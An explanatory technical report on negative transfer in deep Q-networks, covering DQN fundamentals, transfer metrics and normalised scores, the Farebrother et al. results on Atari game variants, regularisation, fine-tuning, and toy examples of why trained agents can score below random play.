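# Negative transfer in deep Q-networks: how agents trained on one game variant perform on others

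## How deep Q-networks learn and how transfer is measured

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that learns to play a game by estimating how much reward will follow each possible action. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the method and tested it on seven games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. The network received only the screen image, the score, the end-of-game signal and the list of possible actions. It did better than every earlier learning method on six of the seven games and outscored a human expert on three.

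Suppose that such a network has mastered Freeway, in which a chicken has to cross ten lanes of traffic, and that someone then changes one setting so that the vehicles' speeds vary instead of staying constant. The chicken, the road and the joystick stay the same, and the way to win is still to go up while dodging cars. We can ask how well the network plays now, and whether its practice leaves it better or worse placed than a network that has never seen Freeway. When earlier training does harm, researchers call it negative transfer. Whether a result counts as harm depends a good deal on the comparison, so the measures need as much explaining as the algorithm.

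### From rewards to a Q-network

In reinforcement learning, an agent and a game interact in a loop. At step $t$ the agent observes a state $S_t$ and picks an action $A_t$, and the game returns a reward $R_{t+1}$ and a new state $S_{t+1}$. For the Atari DQN, the state is the last four screen frames, converted to greyscale and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. It includes several frames because a single frame doesn't show which way a ball is moving. The actions are joystick positions with or without the button, 18 at most. The reward is the change in score, which Mnih and colleagues clipped to +1, 0 or −1 during training so that one learning rate would suit games with very different scoring scales. As a result, large and small gains produce the same reward.

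What the agent should maximise is the return, the sum of all rewards still to come:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At 0.99, a common setting for Atari, a point earned 100 steps from now counts as about 0.37 of a point earned now. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) point out in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that published game scores are undiscounted. Researchers therefore evaluate agents on a slightly different quantity from the one the agents are trained to maximize.

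The value of an action, $Q(s,a)$, is the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and playing as well as possible from then on. Q-learning estimates it by nudging each guess towards a slightly better informed one. With $r$ for the reward that follows, $s'$ for the next state and $b$ for any action available there, the new estimate is a weighted average of the two guesses:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl(r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b)\bigr)$$

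The step size $\alpha$ sets how far each update moves the estimate toward the target value. Suppose the current estimate is 2.0, the action brings a reward of 1, and the best action in the next state has an estimated value of 1.5. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 1.5 = 2.485, and with $\alpha = 0.1$, the estimate moves from 2.0 to 2.0485. Because the target depends partly on another estimate, an error in one state's value spreads to the states that lead to it.

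No table could hold a value for every Atari state. The console's memory has 1,024 bits, which allows up to $2^{1024}$ of them. A DQN therefore replaces the table with a network with weights $\theta$, which takes in the state and outputs one value per action. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, write the loss, the quantity that training makes small, in a form equivalent to

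$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim U}\bigl[(y - Q(s,a;\theta))^2\bigr], \qquad y = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b;\theta^-)$$

Here $y$ is the better informed guess from before, and the square measures how far the network's current estimate is from it. $\tau$ stands for one stored step of play (state, action, reward, next state), and $U$ for a uniform random draw from the replay memory, which in the 2013 experiments held the most recent million frames. The network learns from batches of 32 such steps. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so learning from them in order would be inefficient. It could also make the estimates diverge, because the network's current behaviour determines what it sees next. For example, if moving left looks best, almost all new data come from the left of the screen. Random draws mix in older behaviour and let the network use each step more than once.

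The weights $\theta^-$ belong to the target network, a copy of the main network that stays fixed between refreshes. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, refreshed it every 10,000 steps. The copy keeps each update to the main network from also shifting the target value, so training becomes what *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes as a sequence of supervised regression problems.

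DQN chooses actions with an epsilon-greedy rule. With probability $\epsilon$ the agent acts at random, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimated value. The random actions let it learn about options it would otherwise never try. Mnih and colleagues lowered $\epsilon$ from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames. Agents usually take some random actions in testing too (5% in the main evaluation by van Hasselt and colleagues), so test scores don't depend only on the network's estimates.

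The agent chooses the action with the highest estimated value, so only the order of the estimates matters. Van Hasselt and colleagues note that behaviour would not change if every value were too high by the same amount. But the estimates can be very close together. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports that, for a trained agent in the submarine game Seaquest, the average gap between the best and second-best action was roughly 0.04, while the average state value was about 15. An error of a third of one per cent in a single estimate can therefore change which action the agent chooses. A modest change to the game could plausibly have the same effect, but experiments are needed to show whether the agent would then play slightly worse or do worse than random play.

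### Double DQN, dueling networks and Rainbow

Several of the transfer experiments use descendants of DQN. These are all value-based agents, which choose actions using estimates of future reward. Methods such as PPO instead learn a policy (a rule for choosing actions) directly.

Double DQN reduces a bias in the $\max$ above, which tends to select actions whose values are overestimated. If 18 actions are equally good and the errors in their estimates are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the highest estimate is too high by 17/19, about 0.89, on average. Double DQN uses the main network to select the next action and the target network to estimate its value. This raised the median score on 49 games from 93.5% to 114.7% of human level. Some bias remains because the two networks are related.

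Dueling networks split the estimate into the value of the state and the advantage of each action over the others, so every update improves the state value, whichever action the agent took. Prioritised replay samples more often the steps the agent can learn more from. In *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015), this beat uniform replay on 41 of 49 games. Rainbow combines these three changes with several others, including learning the whole distribution of possible returns, not only the average. Rainbow-IQN, from *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019), replaces Rainbow's way of representing that distribution with a more general one introduced in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

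The name does not always refer to the same set of components. *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* (Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues, 2022), the largest study of Atari variants, kept Double Q-learning, prioritised replay and multi-step targets (which add up several real rewards before using an estimate) but left out the dueling architecture.

### What a variant changes

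Many Atari cartridges had several versions of the game, which players chose with the console's mode and difficulty switches. The Arcade Learning Environment, the standard software for testing agents on Atari games, at first offered only the default version of each game. Machado and colleagues added the switches, and Farebrother and colleagues count 414 variants across 48 games. Game designers made these variants decades ago to entertain people, so no AI researcher could have shaped them to favour a result.

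A variant can differ from the default game in its images, dynamics, rewards or starting point. One mode of Breakout changes the images by hiding the bricks until the ball hits one. Faster bombs change the dynamics of Space Invaders, and some Breakout variants change the rewards by using different scoring rules. Later modes of H.E.R.O., a game about rescuing miners from caves, start the player at harder levels. A single change can fall into more than one category. For example, the difficulty switch in Space Invaders widens the player's cannon, which changes the image and makes the cannon easier to hit.

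Game variants are usually described formally with a contextual Markov decision process, in which a setting $c$ is introduced at the start of each episode. *Explore-Go* (2024) defines this setting as fixed until the episode ends. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same framework and notes that different settings have different starting states and dynamics, which lead the agent into different parts of the state space. The network then has to estimate the value of screens unlike those it trained on, which is a case of distribution shift.

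A network's value estimates can also be wrong on screens that look familiar from training. Rusu and colleagues observe that a change to the dynamics or rewards in a few states can alter values everywhere, because each value is a sum over all later rewards. If only the cars in the ninth lane of Freeway speed up, stepping off the kerb is worth less than before, even though the bottom of the screen looks the same. A network trained on the old traffic will still predict the old value.

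### Zero-shot transfer, fine-tuning and negative transfer

The source is the variant an agent trained on, and the target is the variant it plays afterwards. In zero-shot transfer, researchers test the agent on the target without training it there. In fine-tuning, they continue training the network on the target.

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reviews a large literature, but much of it involves an easier problem than transfer from a single game variant. In *Explore-Go*, for example, the agent trains on a set of tasks and is tested on new ones from the same distribution. An agent that has seen only one version of Freeway has had no chance to learn which features of the game vary.

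The idea of negative transfer comes from research on classifiers. According to *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (2020), Rosenstein and colleagues first found it in experiments and concluded that transfer can hurt when the tasks are too dissimilar. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018) made this loose idea precise in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, defining transfer as negative when an algorithm makes larger errors on the target with the source data than without it. They require the same algorithm in both runs because otherwise the gap might reflect a difference between two methods rather than the effect of the source data.

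Carried over to games, write $J_n(\text{source})$ for an agent's score on the target after training on the source and then for $n$ steps on the target, and $J_n(\varnothing)$ for the score of the same kind of agent after the $n$ target steps alone. Transfer is negative when

$$J_n(\text{source}) < J_n(\varnothing)$$

After fine-tuning, $n$ is large and the right-hand side is an agent that started from random weights and had the same amount of practice on the target. In the zero-shot case, $n$ is zero and the right-hand side is an untrained network, which is very easy to beat, so negative transfer means, roughly, doing worse than chance. Wang and colleagues likewise observed that when a classifier has no labelled target data, the comparison is a weak random model and negative transfer is unlikely.

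An untrained network plays only roughly like a random player. Its weights are random but fixed, and its highest output may be the same action on nearly every screen, in which case the agent repeats that action almost constantly.

Neither comparison involves an expert trained entirely on the target. If such an expert scores 100, a random player 10 and the transferred agent 60, the agent has lost a lot from the change of variant, but its earlier training still helped, so this is not negative transfer by the definition above.

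*Cross-Domain Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Target Apprentice* (2018) gives a simple example of the fine-tuning case. In both the source and target tasks, a controller has to balance the same inverted pendulum, but the target reverses the sign of the control, so a push to the left acts to the right. A learner that starts from the source solution suffers negative transfer because its learned actions now have the opposite effect, while a learner that starts from scratch is unaffected by the reversal.

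Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues (2024), in *Reset & Distill*, found negative transfer on a larger scale in simulated robot-arm tasks. Over 780 two-task runs, they measured transfer as the success rate on the second task minus the success rate when the same task was learned from scratch. In the most striking case, agents learned a task called push-wall almost perfectly from scratch in 3 million steps, but failed to learn it at all after practising a task called sweep-into.

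Networks can lose their ability to learn after long training, but that does not seem to explain the harm here. The agent learned a third task much better after training on both of those, and remedies for a general loss of learning ability did not restore performance on push-wall. The harm varied with the pair of tasks and their order. The runs used PPO and SAC rather than DQN, so they show that earlier training can block later learning, but not how often this happens in value-based agents on Atari.

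Machado and colleagues expected little negative transfer between variants of one game. They argued that it is "less likely" because the variants probably share most of their underlying structure.

The result can also depend on when performance is measured, since an agent may start ahead of one trained from scratch and finish behind it. *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists separate measures for the score at the start of target training (the jumpstart), the final score, and the time an agent needs to reach a chosen threshold. Other studies compare the areas under the two learning curves. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) distinguishes weak transfer, where the evaluation ignores the time spent on source training, from strong transfer, where that time counts against the agent. This report uses the weak definition, which favors transfer.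 If an agent still falls behind under this definition, the time spent on source training was wasted as well.

### Baselines and the normalised score

In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) measured the scores of two agents that ignored what was happening in the game. The Random agent picked a random action on every frame. The Const agent repeated one action for the whole game, and its reported score was the best that any single action achieved.

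Random play and the best constant action are not interchangeable baselines, because which one scores higher depends on the game. In Freeway, random play scored 0.0 and the best constant action scored 21.0, more than any of the five learning agents. In H.E.R.O., random play scored 712 and the best constant action scored 0. An agent that beats random play in Freeway may therefore have learned only to hold the joystick up, and an agent that scores below random play in H.E.R.O. may only have got stuck on one action.

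Raw scores also differ in scale from game to game. van Hasselt and colleagues put them on a common one by setting random play to 0 and a human tester to 1. For transfer, an agent trained on the target takes the human's place:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{S - R}{E - R}$$

Here $S$ is the score of the transferred agent, $R$ the random score and $E$ the score of the target-trained expert, all on the target variant. If $E = 20$, $R = 5$ and $S = 3$, the normalised score is (3 − 5) / (20 − 5), or −0.13, which is negative because the agent does worse than random play. A common alternative, the percentage of the expert's score, gives 3/20 = 15%, which looks like a small amount of transfer even though a random player would get 25%.

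The percentage of the expert's score is meaningless in games where scores can be negative. In Pong, random play loses by 20.7 points on average, and the DQN in the tables of van Hasselt and colleagues wins by 18.9. An agent that drew every game would have 0% of the expert's score but a normalised score of 0.52.

The formula also has weaknesses. When the expert barely beats random play, the denominator is small, so the formula exaggerates minor differences. Small negative values can also mislead. In the same tables, Double DQN gets −0.10% in the game Gravitar, on the version it had trained on, because it scored 170.5 and random play scores 173, a difference too small to interpret. And since $E$ is the score one agent reached, not the best possible score, a transferred agent's value can exceed 1.

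$R$ can also differ between studies of the same game. In Atlantis, Bellemare and colleagues measured a random score of 33,058, while the tables of van Hasselt and colleagues give 12,850 under a different testing procedure. Researchers often copy such reference values; *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still takes its random scores from the early DQN work. That is reasonable for default games, but faster bombs or thicker traffic in a variant change the score from random play, so $R$ has to be measured on that variant.

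The testing rules also affect trained agents' scores. The rules that Machado and colleagues recommend include "sticky actions", where the game repeats the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, so memorising a sequence of moves no longer works. When *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* re-tested Rainbow under these rules, the agent's median score fell from 4.20% to 2.61% of the human world record. The drop is nearly as large as the difference between Rainbow's and DQN's scores.

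### Reading a transfer matrix

With several variants, researchers can train one agent on each, test every agent on every variant, and record the scores in a transfer matrix. The matrix below is an invented example for three variants, using zero-shot normalised scores. Columns are sources and rows are targets, as in Rusu and colleagues' layout.

| Tested on | Trained on A | Trained on B | Trained on C |
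|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.25 | 1.00 | −0.13 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

The diagonal entries are all 1.00 because the transferred agent and the expert are the same agent there, so only the other entries measure transfer. An agent trained on B does well on A (0.70), but an agent trained on A does badly on B (0.25), a difference that a single figure for the similarity of A and B would not show. This asymmetry would make sense if B were A with faster traffic, since an agent that copes with fast cars can probably cope with slow ones, while an agent trained on slow cars may not cope with fast ones.

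The agent trained on C, the worked example above, scores 3 on B, where random play scores 5. Its transfer score of −0.13 is the only case of zero-shot negative transfer in the matrix. The agent trained on B has a transfer score of 0.05 on C, which is close enough to zero that a second round of testing might make it negative.

Each row shows which source is best for a given target, which for C is A. Each column shows how widely one agent's training transfers, and C's agent is of little use on any variant but C. If the matrix showed percentages of the expert's score, as Rusu and colleagues report their results, the −0.13 cell would be 15% and would not stand out.

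In a matrix made after fine-tuning, each cell instead compares the fine-tuned agent with one trained from scratch. Zero means that training on the source variant made no difference. A negative value means that the agent learned the target variant more slowly than one trained from scratch, though it may still play far better than chance.

*Continual World* (2021) contains such a matrix for robot-arm tasks. Most of its entries are positive and a few are negative, with the lowest for a pushing task learned after a peg-unplugging task. Transfer depended more on the second task than on the first. Average transfer had a standard deviation of 0.21 across second tasks and 0.07 across first tasks.

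The diagonal of that matrix shows what happens when an agent continues with the same task. The benefit was smaller than expected, probably in part because the procedure emptied the replay memory at every switch and started the second task with a period of random exploration. Both steps are generally needed when the task actually changes, and the off-diagonal cells include any performance lost to them.

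## DQN on the built-in variants of Freeway, Hero, Breakout and Space Invaders

When Machado and colleagues added the console's switches to the Arcade Learning Environment in 2017, attempts at transfer between Atari games had covered only about a dozen titles, most of them similar, and had usually required an already trained expert network. Variants of a single game seemed an easier test, with less risk of negative transfer. In *Introducing the ALE 0.6*, Bellemare noted that agents had so far played only the easiest levels of their games and suggested training them on one mode and testing them on the rest.

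Farebrother and colleagues ran that experiment with DQN and presented it at a NeurIPS workshop in 2018. Two of the three authors, Machado and Bowling, had also worked on the paper that introduced the switches. The study is small by later standards. It covers nine of the four games' 77 variants, while Rusu and colleagues later tested every variant of three of those games. But it set the pattern for later work, and its results already show most of the difficulties in deciding what counts as harm.

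### The nine variants

For each game, Farebrother and colleagues trained a DQN on the default variant for 50 million frames, or nearly ten days of continuous play. They then froze the network and let it play 100 episodes on each of the other variants. They repeated this procedure five times with different random starting weights. For comparison, they trained networks from scratch on each target variant for the same 50 million frames.

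In Hero (H.E.R.O.), modes 1 and 2 start the player at progressively harder levels, with different mazes and more dangerous obstacles. Breakout's mode 12 hides the bricks. In Space Invaders, mode 1 makes the shields move, difficulty 1 widens the cannon, and mode 9 makes the invaders invisible.

The study describes Freeway's mode 4 inconsistently. One description makes it nearly the same as mode 1, except that the vehicles change speed. Activision's *Freeway Instructions*, the manual that came with the cartridge in 1981, shows that this description is wrong. The manual numbers the games from 1 and the software numbers the modes from 0, so mode 1 is Game Two and mode 4 is Game Five. Game Two has thicker and faster traffic than Game One, the default, with trucks in one of the central lanes. Games Five to Eight have the same amount of traffic as Games One to Four, but the vehicles speed up and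 slow down at random. Mode 4 is therefore the default game with random changes in speed. Rusu and colleagues' classification is consistent with this, since it treats traffic density and speed variation as separate factors.

With the difficulty switch at 0, a vehicle that hits the chicken knocks it back one lane, and with the switch at 1, the chicken returns to the kerb.

Mode 1 changes the number, speed and type of vehicles all at once, so a bad score there cannot be traced to any one of these changes. *JAXtari* (2026), a faster and more easily modified version of the Atari environment, can make such changes separately, with options to halve the speed of Freeway's cars, paint them all black or replace them with bicycles. *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Continual Knowledge Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still use the console's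 modes, training agents on a series of Freeway modes one after another.

### Zero-shot scores

The table gives the average scores, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets where it matters for the comparison. The last column is the constant-action baseline.

| Target variant | Trained on default, zero-shot | Trained from scratch on target | Best constant action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway m1d0 | 0.2 (0.2) | 4.8 (9.3) | 5.0 |
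| Freeway m1d1 | 0.1 (0.1) | 0.0 (0.0) | 4.2 |
| Freeway m4d0 | 15.8 (1.0) | 29.9 (0.7) | 7.5 |
| Hero m1d0 | 82 (89) | 1,425 (1,755) | 75 |
| Hero m2d0 | 34 (39) | 326 (130) | 12 |
| Breakout m12d0 | 43.4 (11.1) | 67.6 (32.4) | 1.8 |
| Space Invaders m1d0 | 259 (88) | 754 (32) | 193 |
| Space Invaders m1d1 | 140 (61) | 699 (31) | 181 (102) |
| Space Invaders m9d0 | 179 (75) | 518 (17) | 175 |

In eight of the nine variants, the transferred agent scored below the agent trained from scratch. The transferred agent failed to generalise, but this result alone doesn't show negative transfer, because only the scratch agent had trained on the target variant.

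The size of the loss varies a great deal. In Breakout, the agent kept almost two thirds of the scratch agent's score and got about 24 times the score of the best constant action. This makes sense, since the ball and paddle look and behave as before, and an agent can keep returning the ball without seeing the wall. The Freeway agent also did fairly well on mode 4, scoring 15.8 there but 0.2 on mode 1. Mode 4 keeps the default's traffic density, which makes this gap much less surprising than it would be if mode 4 were mode 1 with unpredictable speeds added.

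The worst results are on Freeway's mode 1. A DQN scores about 32 on the default game after 50 million frames, according to the benchmark by Machado and colleagues. On mode 1 at difficulty 0 (m1d0), the same kind of agent crossed the road about once in five games, while a player who only held the joystick up would have crossed five times in every game. A policy can score worse than that player only if it sometimes waits or moves backwards, so the agent had learned to do this at the wrong moments.

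The transferred agent's 0.2 is probably no worse than chance and may be slightly better. Unlike an agent that repeats a constant action, a random player presses down as often as up, and it scores 0.0 even on the default game. Scores in Freeway can't be negative, and thicker traffic is unlikely to help a random player. Bellemare and colleagues found that an agent taking one fixed action 95% of the time and a random action otherwise scored 22.5 on the default game, slightly better than the constant action's 21.0.

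The scratch scores on mode 1 are a poor standard too. Their mean of 4.8 and standard deviation of 9.3 would result if about one run in five scored around 24 and the others scored almost nothing. Runs probably fail because Freeway gives a point only when the chicken reaches the far side, so an agent that starts by moving at random may never get a reward to learn from. On m1d1, where every collision sends the chicken back to the kerb, the scratch agents scored 0.0 and the transferred agent scored 0.1, which are both failures. A normalised score would be meaningless here, since the target-trained expert and the random player both score about zero.

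Space Invaders m1d1 is the other variant where the agent did worse than the constant action, scoring 140 against 181. Scores vary widely for both, so the gap could easily be noise. Bellemare and colleagues measured a score of 156 for random play on the default version, but random play may well score less with the wider cannon of m1d1, so we can't tell from these figures whether the agent was worse than chance. The same is true of Hero, because its default game starts from much easier levels than modes 1 and 2.

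### Test scores that rise and then fall

The final scores alone don't show whether the agent never learned anything useful for mode 1 or learned it and then lost it. Farebrother and colleagues therefore tested the agents on the other variants at regular intervals during training on the default. In Freeway, the default score kept improving, but the score on the harder traffic rose at first and then fell back towards zero.

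This is the usual sign of overfitting. Beyond some point, a model fits its training data more closely by learning details that don't hold elsewhere. Overfitting is easy to miss in reinforcement learning because researchers normally train and test an agent on the same game, where more training looks like steady progress.

The curves are also better evidence of harm than the comparison with a constant action, because they show the same agent doing worse on the target after more training on the source. Stopping training early would have given better zero-shot transfer, although nobody could have told when to stop by looking at the default score.

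The agents were responding to what was on the screen, not just replaying a memorised sequence of joystick movements. Machado and colleagues tested an algorithm called the Brute, which does little more than remember the action sequences that have worked best. In Space Invaders, it scored 1,432 when the game was fully predictable but only 148 with sticky actions, which randomly disturb the agent's own actions. DQN scored 673 and 687 in the same two settings, so the disturbances did it little damage. But sticky actions don't change the traffic in Freeway, so an agent can cope with them and still depend on the speeds and spacing of the default game's cars.

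A plausible explanation for the Freeway curves is that the agent first learns that going up is good, which is true in every variant, and then learns when to wait for particular cars. Waiting raises its default score from about 21, which it would get by always going up, to about 32. But what it learns about waiting is specific to the default's traffic, so on mode 1 it could wait almost all the time, especially if its values for "up" and "stay" are so close that a small error reverses their order.

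### Dropout and L2 regularisation

Regularisation methods are standard remedies for overfitting in supervised learning, but researchers had rarely used them in deep reinforcement learning. Farebrother and colleagues combined two of them.

Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training update. Because any unit may be off, training spreads what the network learns across many units. All units are on during testing.

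L2 regularisation adds a penalty for large weights to the DQN loss:

$$L_{\text{reg}}(\theta) = L(\theta) + \lambda \sum_i \theta_i^2$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose two features of the screen always appear together, and the network needs a total weight of 2 on them. Putting all the weight on one feature gives a penalty of $4\lambda$, while splitting it equally gives $2\lambda$. The penalty therefore favours using both features, which helps if one is missing in another variant. It also discourages the large weights a network might need to fit rare details of the training game.

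With both remedies, the zero-shot score rose from 0.2 to 5.8 on Freeway m1d0, from 0.1 to 4.4 on m1d1 and from 15.8 to 20.6 on m4d0. These are the only gains that clearly exceed the variation between runs. On Space Invaders m1d0, the average rose from 259 to 456, but the standard deviation was 221. Scores barely changed on Space Invaders m1d1 and both Hero variants, and the Breakout score fell from 43.4 to 31.0.

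The regularised agent's Freeway scores of 5.8 and 4.4 are very close to the 5.0 and 4.2 that a player gets by holding the joystick up, although the gains look large as ratios. Regularisation may mainly have stopped the agent from learning when to wait, leaving it with its early tendency to press "up". That tendency would be enough to explain the whole improvement on mode 1.

Constantly pressing up can't fully explain the regularised agent's results on Freeway. On m4d0 that strategy scores 7.5 and the regularised agent scored 20.6, so the agent must have been dodging cars better than the unregularised agent did. The mode 1 scores don't show whether the agent was dodging, because an agent that dodges some vehicles and waits too long for others could also score about five points. Counting how often each agent pressed up would be a more direct test. Until someone does that, I'd read the mode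 1 result as the removal of a harmful habit, with little evidence that the agent learned to handle new traffic.

### Fine-tuning on the target

In the second half of the study, Farebrother and colleagues took the networks trained on the default variant and trained them on each target variant for another 50 million frames. This makes the agents trained from scratch a fair comparison, so a score below theirs counts as negative transfer.

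| Target variant | Fine-tuned, source trained without regularisation | Fine-tuned, source trained with regularisation | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway m1d0 | 22.5 | 25.4 | 4.8 |
| Freeway m1d1 | 17.4 | 25.4 | 0.0 |
| Freeway m4d0 | 31.4 | 32.2 | 29.9 |
| Hero m1d0 | 497 | 4,105 | 1,425 |
| Hero m2d0 | 92 | 211 | 326 |
| Breakout m12d0 | 69.1 | 96.1 | 67.6 |
| Space Invaders m1d0 | 926 | 1,034 | 754 |
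| Space Invaders m1d1 | 799 | 920 | 699 |
| Space Invaders m9d0 | 574 | 583 | 518 |

The order of the games is almost the reverse of what the zero-shot scores would suggest. Freeway's mode 1, where the transferred agent had been useless, now shows the largest benefit from earlier training. The likely reason is exploration. A network that has learned to cross one road will sooner or later cross another, and it can then learn from the points it scores, while most agents trained from scratch never scored those first points. Regularisation sped this up considerably. After 10 million frames on m1d0, the regularised agent scored 20.2 and the unregularised one 2.9. This is consistent with the regularised agent already tending to press up, since even five crossings a game provide plenty of reward to learn from, but more general visual features could have had the same effect.

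In Hero, the earlier training hurt performance. Without regularisation, the fine-tuned agent scored 497 on m1d0, compared with 1,425 for the agent trained from scratch, and 92 on m2d0, compared with 326. The m2d0 result is more reliable. On m1d0, the scratch agent's scores have a standard deviation of 1,755, which is larger than the gap between the two agents, so a few lucky runs may explain much of the difference.

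Regularised source training reversed the m1d0 result, raising the score to 4,105. On m2d0 it raised the score to 211, still below that of an agent trained from scratch. The same source agent therefore gives a large benefit on one target and probably some harm on another within the same game. The main difference between the targets is how far into the game the player starts.

An agent's score can also fall during fine-tuning before it rises. The unregularised Breakout agent scored 43.4 on m12d0 before any training on that variant and 11.5 after 10 million frames of fine-tuning, then recovered to 69.1. A study that stopped at 10 million frames instead of 50 million would have reached a much more negative conclusion about Breakout.

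These comparisons leave out the 50 million frames that the fine-tuned agents spent on the default game. To match the total, Farebrother and colleagues also trained scratch agents for 100 million frames. The regularised agents stay well ahead in Breakout and on Freeway's mode 1, where the longer training took the scratch agents only to 7.5 and 2.5. In Space Invaders the advantage nearly disappears. On Hero m1d0 the scratch agent scores 5,027 and the fine-tuned agent 4,105, so for that variant, training on the default first gave no benefit over spending all the frames on the variant itself.

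### Keeping the whole network or only its early layers

Machado and colleagues had complained that transfer experiments with neural networks mix up the features a network extracts from the screen with the policy it builds on them. DQN processes the image with three convolutional layers, followed by a fully connected layer and an output layer that produces the action values. Farebrother and colleagues could therefore separate features from policy, at least roughly, by copying only the early layers from the regularised source network and starting the later ones from random weights.

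Resetting the last layers usually gave worse scores than fine-tuning the whole network, so the old action values were probably not the main obstacle. For most of these variants, the later layers held something useful, even where the values they produced were wrong at first. In Freeway, for example, a network may be badly wrong about when to cross but still assign a higher value to going up than to going down often enough for the agent to find the reward.

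Hero m2d0 was an exception, and it is also the variant where fine-tuning the whole network never caught up with training from scratch. We would expect this if the source agent's action values were interfering with learning, though one variant is weak evidence for a general rule. Later experiments with the small game Catch test in more detail when resetting layers helps.

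## A lava gridworld and Amidar: why learned values can do worse than random actions

Farebrother and colleagues' Freeway agent scored less than a player who only held the joystick up, but it could hardly score below random play because Freeway has no negative scores. In other games, an agent can fall further below random play. A random player sometimes makes the useful move by accident, so a trained agent has to make that move even less often to score lower.

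### From a wrong estimate to a wrong action

A Q-network is trained only on states the agent has reached in its own play. On a screen unlike any of these, the network still outputs one number per action, but those numbers were never checked during training. A lemma in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same contrast for a different kind of learner. It bounds the gap in immediate reward between an optimal policy and a learned one, when all rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$. In states the learner has observed, the gap is at most a small fraction of $R_{\max}$. In unknown states, it can be as large as $R_{\max}$, the largest gap possible.

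An agent that is still learning can correct some of its errors. If it overrates an action, it tries the action, earns less than predicted and lowers its estimate. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how overestimates spread when an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded play and so lacks this feedback. In a zero-shot test the network is frozen, so errors don't spread, but the agent keeps overrating an action however often it fails.

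Suppose two actions are really worth 10.0 and 9.8, and the network overestimates only the second, by 0.3. The agent then chooses the second action because its estimated value is 10.1. *ADDQ* (2025) points out that only local differences in overestimation, like this one, mislead the agent.

This one mistake costs only 0.2, provided the agent plays well afterwards. But the agent chooses again at every step. If no estimate is wrong by more than $e$, each choice gives up at most $2e$, and the discounted sum of these losses is at most

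$$2e + 2e\gamma + 2e\gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{2e}{1-\gamma}$$

With $e = 0.3$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit is 60, six times the value of the better action. Small errors can therefore lead to very poor performance, but they don't make it likely. Two small examples show what other conditions are needed.

### A corridor with its exits swapped

Five cells stand in a row, and an agent starts in the middle one. The two end cells are exits. In training the right exit pays +1 and the left exit pays −1. Afterwards someone swaps the two payments. The agent observes only which cell it is in, so it can't see the change. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the correct values are:

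| Cell | Training: left | Training: right | After the swap: left | After the swap: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 3 (start) | 0.729 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.729 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 | −1 |

Only the rewards at the two ends have changed, but the best action is now different in every cell. Even in the middle, where neither move earns a reward, the values of the two moves have swapped. This is a simple example of Rusu and colleagues' point that a local change can alter values everywhere.

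The transferred agent still goes right and gets −1 every time. A random walk from the middle is equally likely to end at either exit, so it averages 0. An agent trained on the swapped corridor gets +1, so the transferred agent's normalised score is −1. Making 5% of the transferred agent's actions random raises its average only to −0.999.

An untrained network with a fixed preference for one direction would also get +1 or −1 every time, depending on its initial weights, but the average score over many such networks is 0. After training, a network no longer has a chance of happening to prefer the correct direction.

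### One useful action among 18

The corridor agent fails because its knowledge is out of date everywhere, but an error in a single place can also make an agent do worse than random actions. Suppose an agent is against a wall, only one of the 18 joystick actions will get it moving again, and the network ranks another action higher. Since the screen doesn't change, the network's estimates don't change either, and the agent chooses the same action at the next step.

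The trained agent can get free only by taking a random action. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, it takes the action that frees it with probability 0.01/18, or once in 1,800 steps on average. A random player takes that action once in 18 steps on average. Over 100 steps, the random player has a 99.7% chance of getting free, while the trained agent has a 5.4% chance.

If the network ranks the useful action first on a fraction $q$ of its visits to such places, the agent takes it with probability

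$$(1-\epsilon)\,q + \frac{\epsilon}{18}$$

This is less than the random player's 1/18 exactly when $q$ is less than 1/18. A network whose rankings had nothing to do with the game would have a $q$ of 1/18 on average. So a trained policy that makes the useful move less often than a random player must be consistently wrong, rather than just uninformed.

Repeating mistakes can lower an agent's score further, because a few repeated errors can outweigh many correct choices. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) showed this with a DQN that had to label pictures of clothing. The agent lost a point for each wrong guess and kept guessing at the same picture until it was right. On new pictures, it either succeeded at once or repeated the same wrong label at every step. It scored lower than a version that guessed at random after a first mistake, although the two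 had performed equally well in training.

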